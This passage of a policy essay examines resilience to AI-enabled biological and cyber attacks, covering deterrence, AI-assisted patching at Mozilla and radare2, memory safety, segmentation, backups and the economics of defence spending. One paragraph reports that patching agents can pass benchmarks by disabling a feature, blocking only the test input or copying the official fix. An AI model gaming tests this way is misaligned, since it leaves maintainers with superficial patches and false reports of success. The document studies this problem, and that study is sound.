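The title of the Harvard plan also claims that good protection will discourage people from attacking at all. Governments usually try to deter attacks by threatening punishment or by denying the attacker the means to succeed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think both are inadequate in biology, because an attack may look natural, the culprit may be hard to identify, and the tools are widely available. CGSR (2026), a summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also expresses doubt that the usual means of deterrence will be enough. The Harvard group proposes to limit the harm and speed up recovery, so that attackers lose confidence that an attack will spread or bring them any advantage.

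Resilience differs less from denial than the group suggests. The group defines denial to include preventing adversaries from achieving their objectives, which a country does when it contains an outbreak quickly. The plan also uses "resilience" for everything from DNA screening to industrial policy. Its underlying idea is still reasonable, because a government that hopes to weaken an enemy gains little from a disease the enemy can contain, especially if investigators can trace it back to that government.

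Some attackers, however, do not weigh costs and benefits in this way. Esvelt, who sorts possible attackers by what they want, thinks that powerful states and rogue states can be deterred. He thinks the same is true to some extent of extremists who want to use a pathogen for blackmail, since a threat is worth less against a protected country. He also estimates that more than a thousand "zealots" want mass death for its own sake, though few have the necessary skills. He believes the only way to deter them is to show credibly that every method open to them will fail.

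Near-complete protection could deter a zealot who wants to kill millions by making the attack seem pointless. Partial protection probably would not, because a one-in-ten chance of success may be enough for someone with nothing to lose. Someone who wants only to make the attempt or become notorious might go ahead even against perfect defences. There is no record of anyone abandoning a biological attack because a country was well prepared, so the size of any deterrent effect is a guess.

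This weakens the case for calling the strategy deterrence but hardly affects the case for the protection itself. If clean air and respirators prevent nine-tenths of the deaths from an attack, they do so even if the attacker didn't expect it. A budget for these measures would be much harder to justify if it assumed fewer attempted attacks rather than only fewer infections.

Deterrence also requires publicity, as when the United States advertised its stockpile of smallpox vaccine. Governments can announce how many respirators they hold without helping an attacker, but they can't safely announce which DNA suppliers fail to screen. Visible protection in one country may also lead an attacker to choose another. A state can even use protection to support its own weapons, as the Soviet Union did when it stockpiled vaccines for its population while running a huge biological weapons programme. Esvelt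 expects adequate defences to reach rich countries first, and thinks it especially important that they also deter attacks with pathogens that would spread to unprotected people.

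## Protection of software and the services that depend on it

Respirators and clean air work against a pathogen that nobody has identified, and some software defences work against flaws that nobody has found. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still can't encrypt a backup on a disconnected drive. Defenders of software have four broad strategies:

- Repair flaws faster, so that attackers have less time to use each one.
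- Remove whole classes of flaw, using programming languages and designs that make certain mistakes impossible or harmless.
- Limit how far an intruder can get after breaking in.
- Keep essential services running while the computers are down.

Software makers do most of the work of repairing and removing flaws. A hospital or town council that buys its software can install fixes promptly, but otherwise it depends mainly on limiting what intruders can do and preparing to work without its computers.

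### Repair at Mozilla and radare2

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of them for a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a system in which many copies of a model each search one part of the code. The model has to write and run a test that makes the browser misbehave, which filters out plausible but false reports. Mozilla's earlier experiments with AI had produced too many false alarms to be practical.

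The rest of the work was ordinary engineering. Staff had to spot duplicates, judge severity, write and review patches, test them and manage the releases. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla mentions "long days" over several months.

radare2, a free toolkit for analysing compiled programs, has over a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the maintainer, who writes as pancake, describes receiving 372 reports at one in the morning from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. pancake found no false positives among them, a far better result than curl's developers had from the same service. The project's own rules call for fixing any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

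pancake's employer agreed to a couple of weeks of work on the reports, and with the help of several AI coding tools pancake fixed about 200 flaws in four days. But looking for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code turned the 372 reports into roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign.

The Firefox release took over 100 developers roughly two months, by pancake's estimate. The two projects' speeds aren't directly comparable, since a browser with so many users needs much more testing. Still, it would have been hard to imagine one person making fifty repairs a day without AI. The work also depended on an employer's goodwill. Without it, a hobbyist would have had only evenings to fix 372 known flaws.

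Even with better tools, maintainers may not keep up with the reports they receive. Suppose a repair takes ten hours, six to write the patch and four to assess the report, review the patch and release it. If AI wrote the patch instantly, the maintainer would work 2.5 times as fast. Mozilla's monthly fixes rose at least fourteenfold, and a maintainer facing a similar rise in reports would still fall behind unless AI also took over much of the review.

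### What automated repair can do

In 2025, the US military research agency DARPA held a public contest that gave an early measure of automated repair. Seven teams built AI systems to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The organisers first announced 77% and 61%, but later found that they had overcounted the planted flaws.

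The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. Six is a small sample, but the result matters because much of the software underlying operating systems and industrial equipment is written in C.

Models have improved considerably since then. *SoK* (2026), a November survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that AI agents can now find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of one set of real flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84%. Defenders therefore don't need privileged access to a closed model to get a useful first patch. The survey rates patches from publicly available models "capable" and reserves "expert" for models that only selected partners can use.

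These scores probably overstate how many patches a maintainer would accept. A benchmark usually passes a patch if the known attack stops working and the program's existing tests still succeed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that an agent can meet both conditions by switching off the feature or blocking only the input used in the test. The agent may also find the official fix online. If developers train new models on these supposed successes, the models learn to write superficial patches.

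pancake found much the same with the patches that came with the radare2 reports. The flaws were real, but the patches often treated the symptom, missed relevant design decisions or left similar flaws in nearby code. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reports, found that maintainers use fixes labelled as AI-generated less often than others. They also rejected 24% of AI-generated demonstrations of a bug, compared with 5% of the rest. Only 34 of those demonstrations carried an AI label, so the 24% is eight cases, and people may disclose AI use more often when the work is poor.

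AI could also take over some of the review. In one test described in *SoK*, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading of a fix 85% of the time. That is good enough to decide which patches a person should look at first, but a project that merged hundreds of patches on the AI judge's verdict alone could easily let in dozens of bad ones.

A patch also has to reach the people who need it. The security company Chainguard writes in *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) that its bottleneck was disclosing fixes responsibly, never producing them. It had collected more than 40,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches. Many of the flaws exist only in old versions of a program, because the developers have since rewritten the code. The developers reasonably tell users to upgrade, but some can't, so Chainguard has begun to publish patches for the old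 versions. Chainguard sells secure software, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But patches for old versions could help a hospital whose equipment won't run on new ones, provided somebody there can install them.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

Mozilla's engineers had seen several attacks escape from a restricted part of Firefox by tampering with the templates from which the browser builds its objects. They locked the templates so that nothing could alter them while the browser was running, rather than fixing each case separately. When Mozilla later read the records of its AI searches for bugs, it found many attempts to use this route, all of which the change had stopped. This is evidence that a good design can hold up against a strong model, although a future model might find a way around it.

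Memory errors are the largest class of flaws that developers know how to remove. In C and C++, programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. A mistake can let a program write beyond the space set aside for some data, or use memory that it has already given up, and attackers can often exploit such mistakes to take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent nearly all of these errors, either by rejecting the faulty code before it runs or by stopping the program when the error occurs. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but that is much less serious than taking it over.

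Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors, and Google found a similar share among serious flaws in its Chrome browser. These figures come from large programs written mainly in C and C++, so they don't apply to a website written in a memory-safe language. The radare2 reports included memory errors, but also ways to inject commands, bypass login checks and read files outside the permitted folder. Switching to a memory-safe language would not have prevented those other flaws.

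Developers can get much of the benefit of memory-safe languages without rewriting all their existing code. Google began writing most new code for its Android phone system in these languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google's explanation was that new code contains most of the flaws, because people gradually find and fix those in old code.

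AI weakens that reasoning. In 2026, Mozilla fixed a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old flaw, among others, in a browser that experts had tested intensively for years. If old code holds many flaws that only a capable model can find, it is more dangerous than its record suggests, and rewriting it is worth more than it seemed in 2024.

AI should also reduce the work of rewriting software, because a model can translate old code quickly and developers can check the translation by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. Preserving undocumented behaviour that other programs rely on is harder, which is why PHP's maintainers were so cautious. A translation can also introduce new logic errors, and somebody has to understand the new code well enough to maintain it. It makes sense to start with the parts that handle data from strangers, such as images, fonts and network messages,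 because attackers can reach those most easily.

Formal verification goes further than a change of language. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program must do and then prove mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that the code always does it. The proof rules out every flaw of the kinds the specification covers, including those nobody has thought to test for. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps the programs running on it separate. In a 2015 DARPA project, professional hackers who started with access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not use it to take over the flight controls, which seL4 helped to isolate.

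The main obstacle to formal verification has been labour. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, verifying a million-line program such as radare2 would take about 2,300 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this labour because a computer can reliably check each proof a model produces, so failed attempts do not matter. Few other defensive tasks have such a clear test of success.

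The share of flaws that verification would prevent depends on what engineers choose to prove, so no one can give a general percentage. A proof also holds only if its assumptions are true. In 2017, researchers examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the supporting tools or the unverified code around the proven part. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the hard part will be writing the right specification, which requires people who know what the software is for.

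Neither approach protects against stolen passwords or misconfigured systems. Software without bugs will still admit anyone who has the right credentials, and it will still expose a database to the internet if an administrator configures it that way. When AI models broke into real systems during the 2026 security tests, they mostly used basic weaknesses like these, so perfect code would have stopped few of those break-ins.

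### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Firefox runs the code from each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker therefore usually needs one flaw to take over that process and at least one more to get out of it. Many of the flaws that Mozilla fixed were useful only for getting out, so counts of serious flaws can exaggerate the danger.

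Network segmentation applies the same idea to a whole organisation. Administrators divide the network into parts and allow only the connections between them that the work requires. A hospital's reception computers may need to connect to the appointment system, but not to a scanner's controls. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the intruder gains access to one part of the network and must find a way into the next.

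Barriers inside a network make an attack longer, and AI has found long attacks harder than short ones. But this advantage for defenders is shrinking. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built, even though it had no planted flaw, and that the NCSC then published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December 2026. Barriers still give defenders more chances to notice an intruder, but only if somebody is watching for signs of one and can act on them.

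Owners also have to trust the barriers between their networks. In 2021, criminals used a leaked password to enter the business network of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, through an old remote-access account that had no second login step. The company had no evidence that they had reached the pipeline's controls, but it shut the pipeline for several days for fear that they might. If it had been confident that its business and control networks were separate, it could have avoided much of the disruption.

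Phishing-resistant login deals with stolen passwords more directly. In an ordinary phishing attack, an attacker uses a fake website to collect a password and a one-time code, then immediately enters both on the real site. With a passkey or hardware security key, there is no code to type. The device uses a secret key to sign a challenge, and the signature is tied to the site's address, so one made for a fake site won't work on the real one, even if the employee is completely fooled.

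Twilio and Cloudflare, which both provide internet services, faced nearly the same attack in the summer of 2022. Employees received text messages with links to convincing fake login pages, and some at each company entered their passwords. The attackers got into Twilio's systems and reached customer data. The stolen passwords did not get them into Cloudflare's systems, because every employee there had to use a hardware key. The companies differed in other ways too, but the attack on Cloudflare clearly failed at the hardware key. Hardware keys would not have helped with the passwords and access keys that programs use to log in to one another, which people sometimes leave in public code. Administrators need to find and replace those separately.

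### Backups and working by hand

A backup is useful against ransomware only if the attacker can't reach it. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped nearly all of the about 150 servers that controlled who could log in to the shipping company Maersk's network. The servers copied their data to one another, so Maersk had assumed they would back each other up. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it, and Maersk used its data to rebuild the network.

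An offline backup provides the same protection on purpose. The organisation copies its data to a drive that it then disconnects, or to storage that no administrator account can alter for a set period. It should practise restoring the copies and keep several generations of them, in case an intruder was present for weeks before striking. Backups can't prevent an attacker from publishing stolen files.

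Restoring a large network can take weeks. A hospital that can rebuild 20 of its 400 servers a day needs 20 days, so paper procedures that work for a weekend won't be enough. Staff can restore the most important systems first, but planners have to decide beforehand which those are.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, had prepared better. In March 2019, ransomware locked files on thousands of its computers. The company disconnected its plants from one another to stop the spread and ran many of them by hand. It refused to pay the ransom and restored its systems from backups. Most of the company kept working, including the smelters, but the division that shapes aluminium into finished parts at first managed only about half its normal output. The attack still cost roughly $70 million.

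Manual operation mattered even more in Ukraine in December 2015, when attackers opened circuit breakers at three electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. A more modern grid with fewer engineers might have taken longer to recover.

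In the interview *How much should the UK worry about cyberattacks* (2025), an expert observes that most cyberattacks are temporary and reversible. This distinguishes them from pandemics, whose deaths cannot be reversed. But a patient may die because a hospital's systems are down for a day, so how quickly a service recovers matters as much as whether it recovers. Defenders who depend on AI also need a fallback for when it fails. One of GAO's policy options is a set of simple rule-based tools or manual procedures that can take over essential security tasks.

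### Cyber Shield and when to automate

Britain plans to automate much of this defence on a national scale. The NCSC's Cyber Shield plan would use "red" AI agents to probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend them, across government networks and essential industries. The agents would share what they learned and contain break-ins, but each system's owner would keep control of them, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

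Much of Britain's planned AI "Cyber Shield" does not exist yet. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the plan needs six main functions. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC thinks some functions will need significant research progress. Another function would automatically block known malicious domains and networks across the country, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes.

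The NCSC gave no timetable for Cyber Shield in July 2026, but the director of its parent agency, GCHQ, has spoken of a working system within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones on hacking tests. Cyber Shield may eventually be valuable, but organisations will have to defend themselves against several new generations of attackers' tools without it.

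Dave Chismon argues in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. The piece also offers a framework for deciding what to automate. According to Martin, defenders using it judge an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table gives a plain reading of each criterion and applies it to three possible actions.

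| Criterion | Question | Disconnect one office laptop | Block a web address nationwide | Patch a hospital's live records system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How much does the action affect? | One person | Everyone in the country | Every ward |
| Impact | How bad would a mistake be? | A lost afternoon | Minor for most addresses, serious for a bank's | Staff can't see patients' records |
| Criticality | How essential is the system? | Usually not very | Depends on the address | Very |
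| Predictability | Can people tell what will happen? | Yes | Mostly | Not until they test the patch |
| Reversibility | How easily can they undo it? | In minutes | Quickly, once someone notices | Slowly, if it damages data |

Disconnecting a laptop is well suited to automation, but the hospital patch needs a person's decision. National blocking is a harder case because a mistake, though easy to undo, would affect everybody at once. An automatic system could reasonably block new and obscure addresses and refer widely used ones to a person.

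Some actions score badly but can't wait for approval. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* gives the example of an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, which is too fast for a human to authorise. Engineers can instead set and test a rule in advance, as they have long done with the relays that automatically cut off faulty power lines. A fixed rule is less flexible than an AI agent but more predictable.

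### Organisations that can't keep up with patches

On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Many organisations cannot patch that fast. Exposing less is more realistic, and it can greatly reduce the number of flaws an attacker can reach. In the earlier ten-flaw example, if each side finds seven flaws and the defender repairs 12% of what it finds, the attacker has about 6.4 usable flaws. If the organisation then disconnects the systems containing three-quarters of those flaws from the internet, an outside attacker can reach only about 1.6. That is fewer than the 3.1 that would remain if the defender repaired 80% and disconnected nothing. Real flaws aren't spread so evenly, and an intruder who gets in some other way can still use the rest.

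| Measure | Works before a patch arrives? | Works against a stolen password? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates, or renting software that the supplier runs | No, but it shortens the delay | No | One bad update or supplier can affect many customers |
| Fewer systems on the internet | Yes | Partly | Some services have to be public |
| Phishing-resistant login | Rarely | Yes, for people's accounts | Doesn't cover passwords that programs use |
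| Segmentation | Yes | Partly | Takes planning, and people add exceptions over time |
| Offline backups | Yes | Yes | No protection against stolen data |
| Manual operation | Yes | Yes | Slower, and staff have to practise |

For an organisation with one part-time technician, automatic updates, phishing-resistant login and an offline backup seem the best place to start, because none of them requires anyone to follow the news about vulnerabilities. Disconnecting unused remote-access systems should come soon after. Segmenting the network takes more skill, but is often manageable on a small scale. For example, a hospital with a scanner that its maker no longer updates can put the machine on a separate part of the network, allow it to send images to one server, and block all its other traffic.

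## How much to spend, on what, and who pays

A small hospital and a government with billions to spend both have to choose which protections to buy. Both can use the same rule, which is to keep spending until the last dollar prevents no more than a dollar of expected harm (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability).

COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output up to 2024. Suppose an attack would do $10 trillion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss would be $100 billion a year, so a programme that halved the chance would be worth up to $50 billion a year.

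The right budget may be much lower than that ceiling. Suppose the first $10 billion prevented $42 billion of expected harm and the next $10 billion prevented $8 billion. The whole programme would prevent $50 billion of expected harm for $20 billion, but its second half would cost more than it saved.

Nobody knows the chance of such an attack to within a factor of ten, and the answer moves in proportion.

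| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected loss a year | Most that halving the chance is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $500 billion |

A programme that halved the chance for $3 billion a year would be worthwhile on every row, but one that cost $30 billion a year would not be on the first. A planner who thinks the three probabilities are equally likely should use their average, 3.7%, rather than the middle one. Halving the chance would then be worth $185 billion a year. But nine-tenths of that figure comes from the highest probability, so a careless estimate of it can inflate the budget.

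Estimates for engineered epidemics are at least this uncertain. In Righetti's scenario with a more capable AI system, the yearly chance of an epidemic was about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, and the central estimate of deaths was 2.5 million. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) values a life at $1.3 million on average worldwide. At that value, the expected deaths would cost about $33 billion a year, or between $5 billion and $420 billion if only the probability varies across its range. Economic losses would add to these figures.

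Some economists would justify far larger sums. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he models, even when he gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's figure covers existential risk from AI in general, so it can't serve as a budget for defence against misuse.

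### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied the same rule in 2002 to a company protecting a set of information. Let v be the probability of a breach without further spending and L the loss it would cause, so that the expected loss is vL. Spending z on security cuts the probability to S(z, v). The company should choose z to make

[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

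as large as possible. It reaches that point when another dollar of security reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. For two broad families of S, they proved that the best budget never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates the method with a manufacturer of household appliances. One of its databases has a 60% chance of a breach that would cost $100 million, and spending z million dollars divides that chance by (1 + z)².

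| Total spent | Expected loss | Saved by the last $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 million | – |
| $1 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| $2 million | $6.7 million | $8.3 million |
| $3 million | $3.8 million | $2.9 million |
| $4 million | $2.4 million | $1.4 million |
| $5 million | $1.7 million | $0.7 million |

Spending a fifth million dollars would save less than $1 million, so the company should stop at $4 million. That is 7% of the original expected loss, well below the 37% limit, which would have allowed $22 million. The limit is a maximum, though people sometimes quote it as a target.

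Later mathematicians extended the limit to many other forms of S, but others found forms for which it fails. It can fail when protection is all or nothing. If the only useful step is to replace a whole system for $50 million, and doing so would remove nearly all of a $60 million expected loss, the company should replace it even though the cost is 83% of that loss.

A company that follows the rule still spends too little from society's point of view, because L includes only the company's own losses. Suppose the breach in the example would also cost customers and suppliers $300 million. Including everyone's losses quadruples the harm but raises the best budget only from $4 million to $7 million, because each additional million prevents less harm. The extra $3 million would prevent $5.9 million of harm, but only $1.5 million of that would be the company's own, so its managers have no financial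 reason to spend it.

Companies may spend less on cybersecurity than even their own interests justify. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) points out that nobody can observe a breach that was prevented, so security managers struggle to compete for money with colleagues whose projects bring in sales.

Some organisations assume that attackers won't bother with them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. That may have been a reasonable risk while skilled attackers were scarce, but AI makes each attack cheaper, so smaller targets become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone expect many of these firms to spend more only after suffering substantial damage. Worldwide spending on cyber defence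 is projected at $213 billion for 2025, but very little of it protects the organisations that are easiest to attack.

### What pandemic preparedness would cost

Estimates of the yearly cost of pandemics differ widely, mainly because some count only money. An international commission put the expected economic loss at more than $60 billion a year, according to Medical Xpress' *New report* (2016). *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* estimates $570 billion for influenza alone. Of that, $490 billion is the value of lives lost, and the remaining $80 billion is close to the commission's figure. Glennerster and colleagues also count the effect of closed schools and estimate $712 billion a year for all pandemics, with plausible values from $350 billion to $2.1 trillion. They extrapolate from past epidemics, so their estimate does not separately account for AI-assisted attacks.

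The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) sets minimums for government spending, including $15 billion a year for shared international protection. That sum includes disease surveillance, vaccine research and emergency funds, but the panel doesn't give a separate figure for early detection. For comparison, the US wastewater monitoring network has cost about $125 million a year.

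Respirators are much easier to price. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counts about 50 million essential workers in the United States and puts the price of a reusable respirator at $20 to $40. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends a substantial national stockpile of them, starting with 200,000.

| Purpose | Proposed cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
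| Shared international preparedness | $15 billion a year | G20 panel |
| All preparedness, including that $15 billion | $110–220 billion a year, or 0.1–0.2% of world GDP | G20 panel |
| Biosecurity from defence budgets | $12–25 billion a year | G20 panel |
| Capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months | $60 billion, then $5 billion a year | Glennerster and colleagues |
| One reusable respirator for each US essential worker | $1–2 billion | Calculated from FAS's figures |
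| First US purchase of 200,000 respirators | About $10 million | Center for Health Security |

Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the vaccine programme would leave the world more than $500 billion better off than waiting for a pandemic before building the factories. An American proposal in Fortune (2022) has a budget that starts at $511 billion, partly because it includes spare hospital capacity, and predicted benefits of $9 to $15 per dollar. Both programmes pass a cost-benefit test, though the American budget is more than eight times the vaccine programme's initial budget for the whole world. A favourable ratio can therefore show that a programme is worth having without showing that it is the right size.

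The G20 panel's largest figure is less demanding than it looks, because the lower end of its benchmark is about what the world spent before COVID-19, when the panel says the world was largely unprepared. It cites estimates that the world spent $113 billion on preparedness in 2016 and $267 billion in 2021. Where the money goes seems to matter more than the total. In 2022, high-income countries spent $122 per person and low-income countries $3.50, and outside donors supplied 78% of what the poorest countries spent. Those donors are now cutting aid. International funding has also fallen far short of the $15 billion a year that the panel first recommended in 2021.

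### What governments and companies have committed

In October 2026 Britain founded the AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million (about $134 million) of public money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The lab is part of a package of about £600 million, which 凤凰网's *英国投1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI等提供模型额度支持* (2026) itemises, citing a Bloomberg report. Buildings have received more. Defra's *Greater security delivered for the British people* (2025) reports £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre, and Lab Design News' *Engineering the Vanguard* reports £580 million for a defence laboratory.

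| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab, public money | £100 million |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, from OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million, mostly in model credits |
| Research on countermeasures to pathogens | £65 million |
| AI Security Institute, additional funding | £120 million |
| National Biosecurity Centre | £1 billion |
| Defence laboratory at Porton Down | £580 million over four years |

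The companies' share of the lab's funding is worth less than the headline figure. Credits let the lab's scientists use AI models for free, which helps with designing a vaccine, but credits can't pay for a clinical trial or a factory. Providing them also costs the companies less than the list price. None of the lab's first tasks involves respirators or cleaner air, the protections that would work against an unfamiliar pathogen from day one.

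American programmes are larger but less steady. In the 2024 budget year, Congress gave $980 million to the Strategic National Stockpile and $825 million to Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against deliberate attacks. One year of the stockpile's budget would nearly cover the lower cost estimate for respirators. The Trump administration cut a White House biosecurity team of about 30 people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The administration also closed the pandemic preparedness office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began. Thirty officials might cost $10 million a year, only about 1% of the budget for the stockpile whose use they would help to coordinate.

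Securing open-source software would take far less money than defending against pandemics. In 2022 the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation published a plan to do it for about $150 million over two years, and companies initially pledged $30 million. Repairing known flaws would probably cost even less, on a rough calculation. As of November 2026, about 4,460 of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch. If each took ten hours to repair, the work would take about 25 person-years and cost about $5 million at $200,000 a year. If each report led to four findings, as happened with radare2, the cost would be nearer $20 million.

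Few people understand each program well enough to fix its flaws safely, and money helps only if it buys their time. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits mostly paid for finding flaws, which was no longer the main constraint. Shifting even a tenth of such a sum to maintainers' salaries would probably do more good.

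Philanthropists may give much more. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health and for resilience to AI, but gave no timetable. If it spent 1% of that on open-source software, the $250 million would exceed the entire budget of the 2022 plan.

### What an attacker's advantage changes

An advantage for attackers raises the expected loss, but it can also reduce what each dollar of defence achieves, so it does not automatically justify spending more on every defence. If attackers can easily design around a stockpiled vaccine, for example, that is a reason to buy fewer doses and more respirators.

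The advantage does strengthen the case for measures that take a long time to build. Once an attack has begun, governments will find money quickly, as they did for the pandemic in 2020, but a factory will still take years to build. Money spent beforehand should therefore go first to things that couldn't be ready in time if they were funded only after an attack began. Open-weight models now match closed ones within a few months, which is too little time to build a factory.

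Measures that also help in ordinary times deserve priority too, because their value doesn't depend on a guess about attackers. FAS estimates that reusable respirators would cost employers about $3 per critical worker a year, or $150 million a year for all 50 million. Glennerster and colleagues cite a value of $7.2 million per American life, so saving 21 lives a year would justify the cost. They expect a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 about once in 105 years. At that rate, saving roughly 2,200 American workers in each such pandemic would justify the purchase, even if nobody ever released an engineered pathogen. Workers could also use the respirators during wildfires.

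Offline backups help after a fire or a failed update as well as after ransomware, so the case for them depends less on how likely an attack is. Measures that work only against deliberate attackers, such as screening DNA synthesis orders, are harder to justify without a firmer estimate of the threat, but they can still be worthwhile if they are cheap.

The third priority is protecting those who can't pay. A hospital in a poor district may have the least money for protection even though it has the most to lose, and an outbreak that a poor country can't contain will reach rich ones. Each government is tempted to let others pay, because one country's vaccine factories leave more supply for everyone else in a crisis. But wealthy countries can act without waiting for a treaty. In Glennerster and colleagues' model, the United States would gain $61 billion by building enough vaccine capacity for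 its own population even if no other country did, and Brazil would gain $15 billion.

### Prevention instead, and capacity that decays

Prevention and resilience are both worth paying for. Some people would rather spend on stopping attacks than on surviving them, because prevention avoids all the harm and checking a DNA order costs far less than fighting an epidemic. But suppose that $5 billion a year spent on prevention halves the chance of the $10 trillion attack, and that $5 billion a year spent on resilience halves the harm. Either one alone reduces expected losses by $50 billion a year. Adding the second reduces them by another $25 billion, which is still five times what it costs.

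The case for relying on prevention would be stronger if prevention cut the chance of the attack by 95%. Only $5 billion of expected loss would then remain, and the resilience programme would save $2.5 billion, half its cost. But no existing safeguard comes close to a 95% reduction against a determined attacker, and screening DNA orders would not reduce the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that natural pandemics are likely to cost.

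A better objection to spending on resilience is that unused capacity decays. Many American states have thrown away protective equipment bought in 2020 as it expired, and Congress took back money meant to keep mask factories on standby. Reserved capacity can also fail when it is needed. Emergent BioSolutions, which the US government had paid since 2012 to keep vaccine capacity ready, spoiled up to 15 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021.

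Upkeep can cost more than construction, so there is a case for including it in the price. The vaccine capacity that Glennerster and colleagues propose would cost $60 billion to build and $5 billion a year to maintain. At their 4% discount rate, paying $5 billion a year forever is equivalent to paying $125 billion today, more than twice the construction cost. If a government funds only construction, the capacity will probably not work in twenty years. Reusable respirators are cheap to store and maintain. Only the filters need replacing, about every five years, and FAS estimates that the respirators take up 1.5% of the space of an equivalent supply of disposable masks. Distributors can also rotate stock through ordinary sales so that it doesn't expire in a warehouse.

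Employers who don't want to store respirators could arrange purchase options with manufacturers, as FAS suggests, and buy the respirators at the start of a pandemic. But their workers would have to wait for delivery, and the manufacturers might have lost staff to the disease.

### Ways of paying

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Can protect people who have no money | Politicians cut it in quiet years |
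| Liability | Makes companies count harm to others | Fails if the company can't pay |
| Insurance | Spreads losses and can reward good security | One event can hit every customer at once |
| Mandates | Reach organisations that would otherwise do nothing | Organisations may do the minimum and stop |

Public funding suits vaccines, outbreak detection and volunteer-run software, because no seller can charge everyone who benefits. The G20 panel suggests raising part of this funding from health taxes, transport fees and growing defence budgets. Defence money may be steadier than aid, though a defence ministry might put protecting its own troops ahead of civilians abroad.

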